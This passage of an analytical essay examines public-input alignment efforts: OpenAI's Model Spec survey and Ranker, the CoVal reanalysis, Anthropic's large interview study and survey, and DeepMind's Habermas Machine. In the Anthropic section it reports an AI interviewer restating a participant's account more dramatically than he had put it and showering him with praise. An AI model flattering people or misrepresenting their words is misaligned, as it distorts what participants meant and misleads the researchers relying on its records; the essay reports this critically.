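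Other projects give participants tasks other than checking an organizer's wording. In *Fine-Tuning as Repair?*, 65 participants helped curate a dataset for training a small version of Meta's Llama, and another 19 tested the resulting model for gender bias. Testing a model is closer than approving a card to judging the behavior people will encounter, though the testers had not helped shape the data. The forum post *A million authors of alignment* proposes training models on stories that communities write themselves. Organizers would have less to rephrase, but someone would still have to choose the stories.

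The proposal for living constitutions would print minority wordings beside the majority's, to address disagreements that the moral graph leaves out. Beltoft and colleagues would mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. They want the same people to draft both versions, because they expect a separate team to write the minority's version worse.

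Under such a scheme, "only with fellow Christians" might have been kept as a minority wording. But whoever proposes contested status must show that the disagreement meets all three conditions, and a participant working alone with a chatbot for 15 minutes could hardly do that.

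## OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec

Participants in OpenAI's survey judged sample answers from a chatbot, and the company inferred from their judgments how it might change its Model Spec. They wrote no general rules and approved no text, whereas participants in the moral graph project approved a short text about their own values. OpenAI published the method and results in *Collective alignment* (2025), along with a frank list of limitations.

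### Judging answers instead of writing rules

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English, which excluded much of the population in countries such as Mexico and Chile.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts from imaginary users. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained the ranking and scored a rubric, a list of criteria for a response. According to *CoVal*, a reanalysis of the survey by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), participants rated six criteria per prompt on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants on average gave a negative rating to a response that "hints that those less-well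 off are lazy." Each criterion applied only to its own prompt, so participants who added criteria were not proposing rules for the Model Spec.

OpenAI based the prompts on twelve principles from the February 2025 version of the Spec. It chose principles that people could plausibly disagree about, including fairness, empathy, erotica and targeted political manipulation. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a partial copy of the announcement, includes one prompt, a request for "a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini" that permits explicit language. To get a range of responses, the researchers had a model generate different views of the ideal answer and then write responses to match.

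This design made it hard for participants to raise subjects OpenAI had not thought of, which people could do in Anthropic's 2023 process.

But judging concrete cases has the advantage of showing how people would apply a principle. The daughter who wanted straight answers about her father's pills, for example, could have ranked a frank reply above a polite but evasive one.

### The Model Spec Ranker

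To compare participants' rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four responses according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the Ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

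OpenAI concluded that participants "largely agree with the Spec", but they did not review the Spec as part of the survey. The 80% figure measures how similarly people and one model ranked a set of responses.

The announcement does not define agreement. The most likely unit is a pair of responses. Four responses make six pairs, so 80% would mean that the Ranker and a typical participant ordered nearly five of the six the same way, compared with three expected by chance. The figure also depends on whether OpenAI compared the Ranker with individuals or with an averaged ranking, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between people and so makes any predictor look better. In a later round, Hitzig and colleagues predicted people's preferences using rubric-based scores, which matched individual participants' choices a little over 60% of the time but matched the crowd's averaged ranking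 on about 75% of pairs.

A second problem is that the Ranker may agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI notes that the underlying model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influences how it interprets the rules. If the Ranker simply ranks highly the answers that most people prefer, it will agree with participants whatever the Spec contains. OpenAI could test this by running the Ranker without the Spec, or with a very different one, and measuring how far agreement falls, but the announcement doesn't report such a test.

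The Spec is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of the statement that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to different rankings depending on how one reads "generally". The company's policy staff could supply the intended reading during internal review, but not for the hundreds of thousands of rankings the research required.

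The 80% figure is still useful, mostly for comparing topics, because the Ranker's general biases probably affect most of them. It is a reasonable guide to where the public and the Spec disagree, which is mainly how OpenAI used it. Agreement on everyday requests could well be higher, since OpenAI deliberately picked prompts on which people might disagree.

### Two routes from rankings to rules

The researchers concentrated on the largest gaps between participants and the Ranker, and tried two ways of turning them into proposals.

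In the automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement in the rankings and written reasons, then proposed changes to the Spec. The researchers gave the Ranker the changed Spec and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. One version of the loop read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, while another read a single conversation at a time to catch subtler points. The proposals from these two versions overlapped substantially.

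In the researcher-led loop, a person proposed changes after reading the participants' preferences. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated loop missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The announcement does not reproduce the conversation, but the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a similar example. A user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. The Spec recommends a reply that expresses concern and suggests a crisis helpline instead of one that names hardware stores.

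A reader who thinks about why participants preferred the first kind of reply will probably see the danger they saw. A model searching for patterns might conclude only that participants like sympathy. But the researcher also went beyond what participants had written, as Borland did with her grandmother's story, and could have read too much into their answers.

The automated loop can process far more people than a researcher can, and others can rerun it if the company publishes its instructions, whereas nobody can rerun a researcher's intuition. However, OpenAI used the Ranker both to find the disagreements and to test the solutions. A proposal could pass because its wording happened to steer GPT-5 Thinking in the right direction, and another model might respond differently to the same wording. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the model and that a process with many automated parts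 "may not offer enough legitimacy", because people find such parts harder to interpret.

### How one set of rankings can support two rules

Both routes face a difficulty that a small invented example makes clear. Suppose ten participants see the prompt "Does homeopathy work?" and four responses.

| Response | States a conclusion | Cites studies |
|---|---|---|
| A: friendly and clear | Yes | Yes |
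| B: blunt and clear | Yes | Yes |
| C: lists what supporters and critics think | No | No |
| D: declines to discuss it | No | No |

All ten participants rank the responses A, B, C, D. One researcher proposes the rule "When the evidence on a health claim is clear, state the conclusion." Another proposes "Cite studies when discussing health claims." Both rules, like the participants, rank A and B above C and D. If the old Spec favored C, either rule would bring the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants', and the test would not show which rule the participants wanted.

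The rules conflict when one response states the right conclusion without a source and another summarizes six studies without reaching a conclusion. The first rule ranks the unsourced conclusion higher and the second ranks the summary higher, but the ten participants never saw such a pair.

Their written reasons might help. Perhaps six wrote that they liked getting a straight answer, and four that they liked seeing where the facts came from. All ten would then have agreed on the ranking, but for different reasons. An organizer with only the ranking would report full agreement on whichever rule it happened to write down.

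A survey with many prompts reduces this problem, since other prompts may separate conclusions from citations. But more prompts do not help if the model that writes the responses nearly always includes both together. The surest remedy is to go back to the ten people and show them both rules, or two new responses that differ in only one respect. OpenAI agrees in principle, writing that establishing the truth would require asking people directly about the proposed change and its effects on the model's behavior.

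### What OpenAI adopted and what it set aside

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which explain more clearly something participants want that already fits the Spec's principles, and changes of principle, which alter what the Spec requires. The company warned that it was less likely to change rules with higher authority, since they override the others.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy and product changes already under way. They also considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. The research team kept revising the proposals by hand during these discussions.

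OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the main outcomes and OpenAI's reasons. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same outcomes and reasons.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic | Adopted | It clarifies the existing rule | Contains the new wording |
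| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Substantial risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale | Still prohibits it |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work | Still restricts it |

OwnYourAI calls the political clarification "one of the adopted changes", so there were probably others. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. This usefully makes clear that a model may write a speech for a named candidate, but it did not move the boundary between permitted and prohibited content. Both of the proposals that OpenAI set aside would have moved such a boundary.

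The *Model Spec* uses an example to make a good argument for refusing tailored persuasion. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The approved reply offers relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion tailored to him. According to the commentary, if the model complied, anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who saw only the man's request could easily miss this, because the person at risk is not in the conversation.

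The survey's design therefore put participants at a disadvantage, because OpenAI showed them isolated conversations and its reviewers then gave weight to risks that such conversations do not reveal. OpenAI could have explained the problem of impersonation to participants and asked them to rank the responses again. If they had still wanted tailored content, their preference would have been informed. OpenAI might still have been right to refuse, since people who use a chatbot cannot consent on behalf of the voters it might target.

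Participants wanted erotica to be allowed, which OpenAI had already said it hoped to do. The October Spec notes that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version came out in May 2024, and that the company was exploring how to offer one in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally reliant on a chatbot. The survey added support for this plan, which remained on hold.

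Publishing these refusals and the reasons for them was still a step forward. Anthropic named the one public principle it added to Claude's constitution, but its announcement gave no comparable explanation for leaving out the rest. A participant in OpenAI's survey who wanted tailored political content can read why OpenAI refused and dispute the reason, although the survey did not oblige anyone to listen.

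### Tracing a change back to the public

The political clarification is easy to trace because OpenAI announced it. Other passages in the October Spec fit what participants wanted. Under one, the model should respond supportively to a credible risk of suicide even when the user does not state the intent explicitly. In an example about "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, the model may criticize pseudoscientific practices. The survey may have prompted both passages, but the Spec doesn't cite a source for either, and OpenAI had other reasons to write about suicide risk.

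In March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as "a transparency and accountability tool" and reported that many changes since the first release had come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to collect democratic input. Its interest in democratic input goes back to its 2023 grants. Readers could check OpenAI's account if a short note beside each change named the survey or complaint that led to it.

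OpenAI has also kept revising the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The summary mentions neither political persuasion nor erotica, so it gives no sign that this update reversed either decision.

Outsiders can check the earlier steps more easily than the internal review, which they cannot repeat. OpenAI released the survey data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. According to LLMBase, the data include participants' written justifications in several languages. A critic could use the data to look for evidence that people wanted the political clarification, or to repeat the comparison with a different model as the Ranker.

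### The 2026 reanalysis

OpenAI's first analysis looked for preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research. Looking for shared preferences suits a document that sets one default for everyone, but it hides the people who wanted something else.

Hitzig and colleagues showed some of that disagreement in January 2026. They used the rubrics, which record what people wanted from each response as well as which response they preferred. Language models first removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. Although the survey had 1,000 participants, each prompt had an average of only about 17.

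The researchers published the criteria in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all usable criteria, including those that conflict. CoVal-core keeps up to four per prompt. Language models helped merge and reword these, and people then reviewed them. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

In one published example, the prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The full version includes one criterion for "a clear moral objection" to discrimination and another for a neutral tone that does not scold. The core version has neither, so it no longer shows that participants disagreed about whether to reproach the manager. A criterion to avoid "endorsing or repeating" sexist stereotypes apparently became an instruction to challenge them, which is more demanding. The merge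 may have drawn on another criterion, which suggested mentioning successful women, but the meaning still changed.

One criterion on universal basic income suggested considering a payment that would "prevent people starving" without covering all their bills, so that they still had a reason to find work. The core version keeps this idea but expresses it in the language of a policy paper, referring to "subsistence-level UBI designs" that "preserve incentives". Both versions are public, so anyone can see such edits and disagree with them.

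The researchers also used the rubrics to score responses. In CoVal-full, each criterion that a response satisfies contributes this amount:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The researchers add up the contributions and divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person writes and rates 10 (10 × 1 = 10). Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion has only its writer's rating. The formula protects unusual concerns, which the consensus measure in Anthropic's process did not, but it also lets one person with a strong view count as much as sixteen with moderate views. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that no single way of combining preferences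 is correct, and they released the raw data partly so that others could try different methods.

In the original survey, the CoVal-full scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on 61% of pairs and the CoVal-core scores on 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers consider this a reassuring check. It is also a reason to be cautious about inferring rules, because agreement was this low even though the participants had rated the criteria themselves, with the responses in front of them. Either the criteria capture only part of why people preferred one response to another, or the scoring loses much of what they capture.

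In a follow-up, the researchers recruited 982 people to rank a new set of responses to 140 of the prompts: the crowd's earlier favorite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. This is close to the solution in the homeopathy example, since people's rankings of new responses can show whether an organizer has understood why they liked the old ones. The larger the difference between two responses' scores, the more often people preferred the higher-scoring one.

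Of the 982 people, 685 had taken part in the original survey, so OpenAI reached most of that survey's participants again. These returning participants saw only prompts they had rated before, and could have judged whether a proposed rule matched what they had meant. The follow-up instead asked them to rank more responses and did not show them the proposed changes to the Spec.

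## Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer to ask 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages what they wanted from AI, whether they were getting it and what they feared. This was much closer to oral history than OpenAI's survey, in which participants judged imaginary users' conversations and had little chance to talk about themselves. *What 81,000 people want from AI* presented the results in March 2026.

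The study's set questions did not ask for general rules, and nobody turned the answers into principles or drafted a constitution from them. Anthropic writes that the interviews give it a sense of what people want from AI, "which informs how we build Claude." Participants can check very little of this, since in the March results Anthropic announces further research but does not name any change in Claude's behavior. That research appears to include Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, which found that people's wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

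### Fixed questions and follow-ups

Anthropic (2025) first tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals and explained how it works. Staff give the model a research goal, hypotheses and advice on interviewing. The model drafts a plan, people edit it, and the model then conducts written interviews that take 10 to 15 minutes each.

Two participants in the larger study posted their transcripts online, one in a blog post titled *anthropic research subject #80,508* and the other in a code repository named *what the ai*. Both interviews follow the same plan. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, then what they would have AI help with if they could "wave a magic wand". Next it asked about a time when AI had felt like a step toward that vision, and about ways of developing AI that would go against it. Finally, it asked whether it had missed anything.

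In between, the interviewer improvised follow-up questions. The blogger wanted help with research and planning so that he could be "the conductor of the symphony", and the interviewer asked what mattered to him about that role. The other participant wanted a partner for 3D modeling, and the interviewer asked what larger hope was behind that wish.

The interviewer's follow-up questions affected the results. According to Anthropic, many people began by talking about productivity but named other priorities when asked about the hope behind it. A wish to automate e-mail "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family." A good oral historian might well ask the same follow-up, but "in actuality" treats the second answer as the real one. People may want both things, and some will come up with a larger hope because the interviewer has just asked for one.

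### What participants agreed to

Anthropic told users before they took part that it would use their responses for research and might publish them in its findings without identifying details. The company also said it would use what it learned to improve its models and services. Anthropic says on a help page about the December sessions that it stores the interviews for up to five years. If users had turned on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer could use their earlier conversations.

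The interviewer began by asking people not to share private information, such as health details, but many did. The published quotations include some from a mute office worker in Ukraine and a freelancer who had been misdiagnosed for nine years. In some quotations, a general description in brackets replaces the name of an illness.

New terms cover sessions after March 23, 2026, five days after the results came out. Under these terms, Anthropic publishes de-identified responses according to choices participants make during the session. This gives participants more control than the December notices described. But a supplementary privacy policy lets Anthropic share interview data with selected outside researchers and journalists.

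### One main hope per person

Claude sorted each interview into one of nine categories based on what the person most wanted from AI. The largest was "professional excellence" (18.8%), followed by "personal transformation" (13.7%), "life management" (13.5%) and "time freedom" (11.1%). A person's concerns could fall into more than one category, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average.

A single label makes hopes easy to count, but it can leave out much of what a person said. The blogger wanted AI to take over the small tasks that piled up, which sounds like "life management". He wanted this so he could get to the work where he added the most value, which sounds like "professional excellence". His image of arranging and mixing the music would fit "creative expression". All three labels are defensible, and he cannot tell from the results which one Claude gave him.

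The figures for concerns also depend on how Claude counted. Asked about unwelcome ways of developing AI, 26.7% of people mentioned unreliability. When Claude searched the whole interview for unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, the share was 37%. Both figures are on the study page, and a journalist could quote either.

Claude also selected quotations as representative. Staff then reviewed those chosen for publication to remove anything that might identify the speaker. This review protects privacy, but checking whether a cut has changed a quotation's meaning requires a separate comparison with the transcript. Anthropic also removed the names of other companies' AI products, so readers cannot always tell whose chatbot a grateful participant was using.

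### A lawyer in India reads *Hamlet*

The study page shows one quotation in two lengths. In the longer version, a lawyer in India describes a phobia of maths and a fear of Shakespeare, because "the English felt beyond my abilities". The lawyer had read 15 pages of *Hamlet*, with AI translating paragraphs into simple English, and had gone back to trigonometry. The quotation ends, "I've learned I am not as dumb I once thought I was."

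The shorter version puts a full stop after "Shakespeare" and drops the explanation. Anthropic doesn't mark this cut, although it marks cuts with dots in many other quotations on the same page. The loss is small because the rest of the remark makes the explanation easy to guess. Both versions also keep a slip in the last sentence, which is missing an "as". But someone who sees only the shorter version has no reason to suspect a cut, and the longer one may also have unmarked cuts, which a reader could find only by checking the transcript.

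The lawyer appears again in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of its planned annual reports on how well it is meeting its charter. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that the lawyer "feared the dense prose of Shakespeare" and began reading *Hamlet*.

| Part of the remark | Longer quotation | Shorter quotation | Public Benefit Report |
|---|---|---|---|
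| Phobia of maths after doing badly at school | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| Fear of Shakespeare | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reason for the fear | The lawyer's abilities | Left out | Shakespeare's "dense prose" |
| Help from AI | Simple English | Simple English | Left out |
| Progress with *Hamlet* | 15 pages | 15 pages | "Began reading" |
| Return to trigonometry | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| Feeling less "dumb" | Kept | Kept | Left out |

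The paraphrase changes the reason for the fear. The lawyer had felt incapable, but in the foreword the reason is the difficulty of Shakespeare's "dense prose", even though most of *Hamlet* is in verse. Because the paraphrase omits the simple English, a reader may also think the lawyer read Shakespeare's original words. The preceding sentence in the foreword is about people who wanted more time outside work, which the lawyer does not mention in either quotation.

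Amodei had one sentence for this story. The lawyer would surely recognize it and would not be embarrassed by it. But Beatrice Hanson also recognized the events in her granddaughter's essay and still felt that the story was no longer hers. The lawyer might well say that the important part was the last sentence, about not being dumb.

### Reusing a worker's sentence

The foreword also quotes an office worker in Colombia. On the study page, the quotation reads, "With AI I can be more efficient at work ..." The foreword prints only the part after the three dots, starting it with a capital letter and giving no sign that anything came before it.

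The study had already used this quotation to illustrate people whose deeper priority was life outside work. The cut then removed the worker's interest in being efficient. Professional excellence was the most common hope in the study, but none of the four participants in this passage of the foreword represents it.

Amodei presents the four quotations as part of her evidence that AI's benefits "are already starting to arrive." The Colombian worker's quotation slightly supports this, since it describes something that happened. The South Korean quotation, "I just want AI to give me back my time", does not, because it expresses a wish. The study page also set benefits beside harms, which Anthropic called "light and shade", and quoted an American writer who had lost a job to an AI. The passage in the foreword includes no example of harm.

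The consent terms probably covered this reuse, though that depends on what counts as a finding. The December notices allowed Anthropic to publish anonymized responses in its findings. The foreword reports a finding, that many users wanted more time for life outside work, and both remarks were already public when Amodei used them.

The purpose had changed, though. Anthropic's web page for the *Public Benefit Report* describes it as taking stock of what the company does to serve the public benefit. Someone who agreed to help with research might not expect to appear as evidence in a company's assessment of its own record. An oral historian would have warned the worker beforehand that others may reuse a published interview in many ways. Anthropic could also have asked the worker through the Claude account used for the interview, although by then staff may no longer have been able to match the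 quotation to the account.

### A participant's own copy

The developer Cody Bromley almost certainly wrote the blog post. It describes an app called Blankie as the writer's own, and Bromley's *Blankie* page (2025) credits him with building it. He saved a copy of his interview on December 9, 2025, because he found the conversation interesting, and was later glad he had, since the interview did not stay in his chat history. When the results came out, he recognized many of his themes in them but found that Anthropic had not quoted him.

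One participant's transcript shows how much an interviewer can rephrase before any analysis begins. The interviewer starts nearly every reply by restating what he had just said. Some restatements are accurate and use his own words, such as "collaborative" and "replacement". Others add to what he said, as when he wanted to be a conductor and the interviewer called him "the conductor and composer".

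Near the end, the interviewer changed Bromley's account more. Bromley said that when he was ill and stressed, he had talked to a chatbot that encouraged him to dwell on his insecurities and frustrations. He said he had been "lost in a pretty bad mental space for a few days". The interviewer described this as "losing your sense of self" and said the chatbot had amplified his "confusion". Bromley had mentioned neither, and his own description was much milder. He did not correct the interviewer, which then asked him how AI systems should handle such moments.

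The transcript keeps both the participant's words and the interviewer's restatement, so an analyst can go back to what he said. But a model that classifies or summarizes the conversation also processes both, and the interviewer's version is more dramatic and polished. Excluding the restatements when choosing labels and quotations would be simple.

The interviewer was also full of praise, calling one answer "beautifully articulated" and another "a profound insight". This may have encouraged Bromley to talk, but it also showed him which kinds of answer drew praise. He had complained earlier about AI products that rewrite a user's instructions, and said it sometimes seemed that the model was "preferring what it wants instead of the prompt as given."

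In the other transcript, the interviewer once asked the participant to check a restatement. It suggested that the participant wanted AI to multiply human creativity and worried that AI would replace people instead, then asked, "Does that sound right?" The participant answered "basically, yeah", but added that they would also like AI to replace humans in boring work. One extra question brought out a qualification that the restatement had missed. The interviewer did not repeat the question after its later restatements, and it did not ask Bromley anything similar.

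Anthropic quotes a student in Japan on the loss of human autonomy. The student told the interviewer that Claude seemed to be drawing the line between them, and added, "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion." It is unclear from the excerpt whether the student meant the interview or long use of Claude. If the student meant the interview, a faithful transcript would not be enough to establish what the student thought.

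### The Shoah Foundation as a benchmark

Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. It cites two earlier records, the World Bank's Voices of the Poor project and the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive, which holds testimonies from survivors and witnesses of the Holocaust and other genocides. It puts both at around 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the archive at roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies and finds Anthropic's claim plausible.

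This comparison is based on the number of people interviewed, but the archive has more hours of interviews. Its testimonies typically last about two hours, so 52,000 of them come to more than 100,000 hours. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, at 15 minutes each, come to about 20,000 hours.

The two collections also give readers different access to what participants said. People in the archive give their names and tell their stories on video, and their relatives can look for them. Visitors can watch whole testimonies at subscribing universities and museums, and some online. If a book quotes a survivor, a reader can find the recording and listen to what came before and after. Anthropic's study page offers percentages and a searchable wall of quotations, in which the lawyer is identified as "Lawyer, India", but readers can't look up the rest of the lawyer's interview.

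Privacy is a strong reply to much of this. Survivors who recorded testimony for the archive did so to bear witness, usually under their own names, whereas Claude users answered a pop-up on the understanding that Anthropic would remove identifying details from anything it published. One user was living in a homeless shelter, and another compared confiding in Claude to an emotional affair. Many would have said less, or nothing, if they had expected their names to be published.

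Removing names from whole transcripts would not always protect participants. Bromley mentioned his app in the interview, and anyone who searches for it will find his name. Checking 80,508 conversations in 70 languages for such clues would be a huge task, and a machine would miss some.

Anthropic could have marked its cuts and given each participant a copy of their interview without compromising anyone's anonymity. It could also have asked for volunteers willing to have their transcripts published. All 1,250 professionals in its test agreed to this, and Anthropic released their interviews for other researchers to study. Those participants came from paid survey platforms and talked mostly about their jobs, so their transcripts were less sensitive than a widow's or a soldier's. Still, transcripts from even a few hundred volunteers in the larger study would have let outsiders compare some quotations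 with their sources.

### When the company is also the interviewer

Critics of the study have focused on who asked the questions and who interpreted the answers. ThePrint, an Indian news site, pointed out that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study and asked about positive visions first. The site concluded that such a tool gives people a voice and also "shapes what they say".

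Anthropic acknowledges that the order of questions may have made people dwell on the positive, and that its participants already found Claude useful enough to keep using it. It defends one particular result, that hopes and fears about the same thing tend to go together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that if the interview plan had produced this pattern, the pattern should be about equally strong for every topic, but the ratio varied from 1.6 to 3.0.

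This is a reasonable argument that the plan did not create the whole pattern, but the plan could still have strengthened it on every topic, on top of real differences between topics. This is quite likely, because the question about concerns asked people how AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision", and someone who has just described a hope will tend to name the matching fear. Anthropic could test this by asking half of a new sample about their fears first.

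Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews and reports that people whose work is more exposed to AI worry more about losing their jobs to it. flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* calls this second study's design "shockingly awful". Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from what they wrote, rated their productivity gains on a seven-point scale and decided whether they felt threatened. Anthropic's own staff then did the analysis and review.

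The objection is sound, despite its harsh tone. When one model conducts the interviews, sorts them and picks the quotations, it may make the same mistake at every stage, leaving no mismatch for anyone to notice. A second reader with the transcripts could catch the mistake. Human researchers who interpret their own interviews have the same problem, as Borland found when she interviewed her grandmother, but her grandmother was able to write back and dispute the interpretation.

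Interviewees may also have held back because they were talking to Anthropic's own product. Susan Hamlin had a practical reason to be polite to a visitor she took for a welfare worker. Claude users had less at stake, and some were blunt. One American said Claude had reinforced a false picture of problems in the family and should have been more critical. A South Korean described losing a friend after talking to Claude instead of repairing the friendship.

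The ratings from the test with professionals are too high to help much on this point. 97% of participants felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, and 99% would recommend the format. Anthropic also found that 65% of them described AI's main role as helping them with a task rather than doing it for them, while in a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, only 47% of the tasks were of that kind. The two samples contained different people, who may also have used other chatbots, so the gap does not show that anyone was untruthful, but it is a good reason not to treat an interview as a record of behavior.

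### A survey with the answers already written

At almost the same time as the interviews, Anthropic also surveyed the US public about AI. Anthropic (2026) reports the first results of this online survey, the Anthropic Public Record, which covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who never use AI.

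Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and went through a list of 20 possible harms. Each choice, such as "curing diseases", was counted as given, so nobody had to condense the answers and risk misquoting them. But Anthropic had written the list of hopes in advance, so respondents could not choose one that wasn't on it, such as "cook with my mother".

In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes, while in the interviews only 9.4% had a main hope in the category "societal transformation", which covers disease along with poverty, climate and inequality. Americans in general may care more about cures than Claude users do, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. The magic-wand question in the interviews asked what AI could do for the person answering, and each person's answer counted once. The survey let people choose three hopes from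 a list that included cures, which could have prompted people who would not have thought of them.

The figures for worries differed in a similar way. In the survey, 64% of respondents were worried about job loss, while 22.3% of interviewees brought up jobs and the economy. The survey counted everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest of five points on the scale. An organizer can therefore shape the result of a fixed list too, by deciding how worried a person has to be to count as worried.

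The survey also suggests what the interviews missed by including only Claude users. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI. A study of users will therefore probably make the public seem less worried than it is, even if it quotes those users carefully.

The survey included questions about who should control AI. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, and 71% wanted the government involved. The interviews had no set question about who should be in charge, but 14.7% of interviewees raised the governance of AI as a concern.

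## Tests of language models as editors of public opinion

Anthropic and OpenAI both used language models to summarize their participants' answers. Few organizers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so faithful representation increasingly depends on how well models summarize them. In experiments, participants often like what the models write, but summaries of large groups' opinions tend to leave out unusual views and objections.

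### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

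Each member of a group spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the software used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write new drafts, and participants ranked those and chose between the first winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and the members of a group never talked to each other.

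Giving everyone an equal vote in the simulated election does not protect a minority. Suppose three people want to lower the voting age to 16 and two do not. Draft A supports the change, draft B suggests trying it in local elections, and draft C opposes it. Three people rank them A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, even if all five people could have accepted B. The minority's protection therefore depends on which drafts the machine offers and on the round of criticism.

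The round of criticism helped. Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a position on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants also preferred the revised statement in 64 to 68% of cases. In a test with 245 people, statements that drew on the criticisms were preferred to statements written without them, so the preference was not due only to the extra effort.

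This measure covers only which side a statement takes, so a statement could be at the right point on the line and still omit the two objectors' reasons. People also moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32% of the time and the minority 20 to 26%.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write the group statement. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. It was usually longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed it more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and less influenced by the writer's own opinion. Their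 ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

The machine wrote better first drafts than briefly trained amateurs did. The human mediators received no round of criticism and, unlike a professional facilitator, did not talk to the group. Groups also converged when they had preferred the human's statement, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from the procedure rather than the machine.

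The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The results were similar. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

These findings come from Chinchilla, a model DeepMind introduced in 2022, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. Still, the researchers' small model, trained on people's actual preferences, outperformed the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro working from instructions alone.

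### Bigger groups and AI representatives

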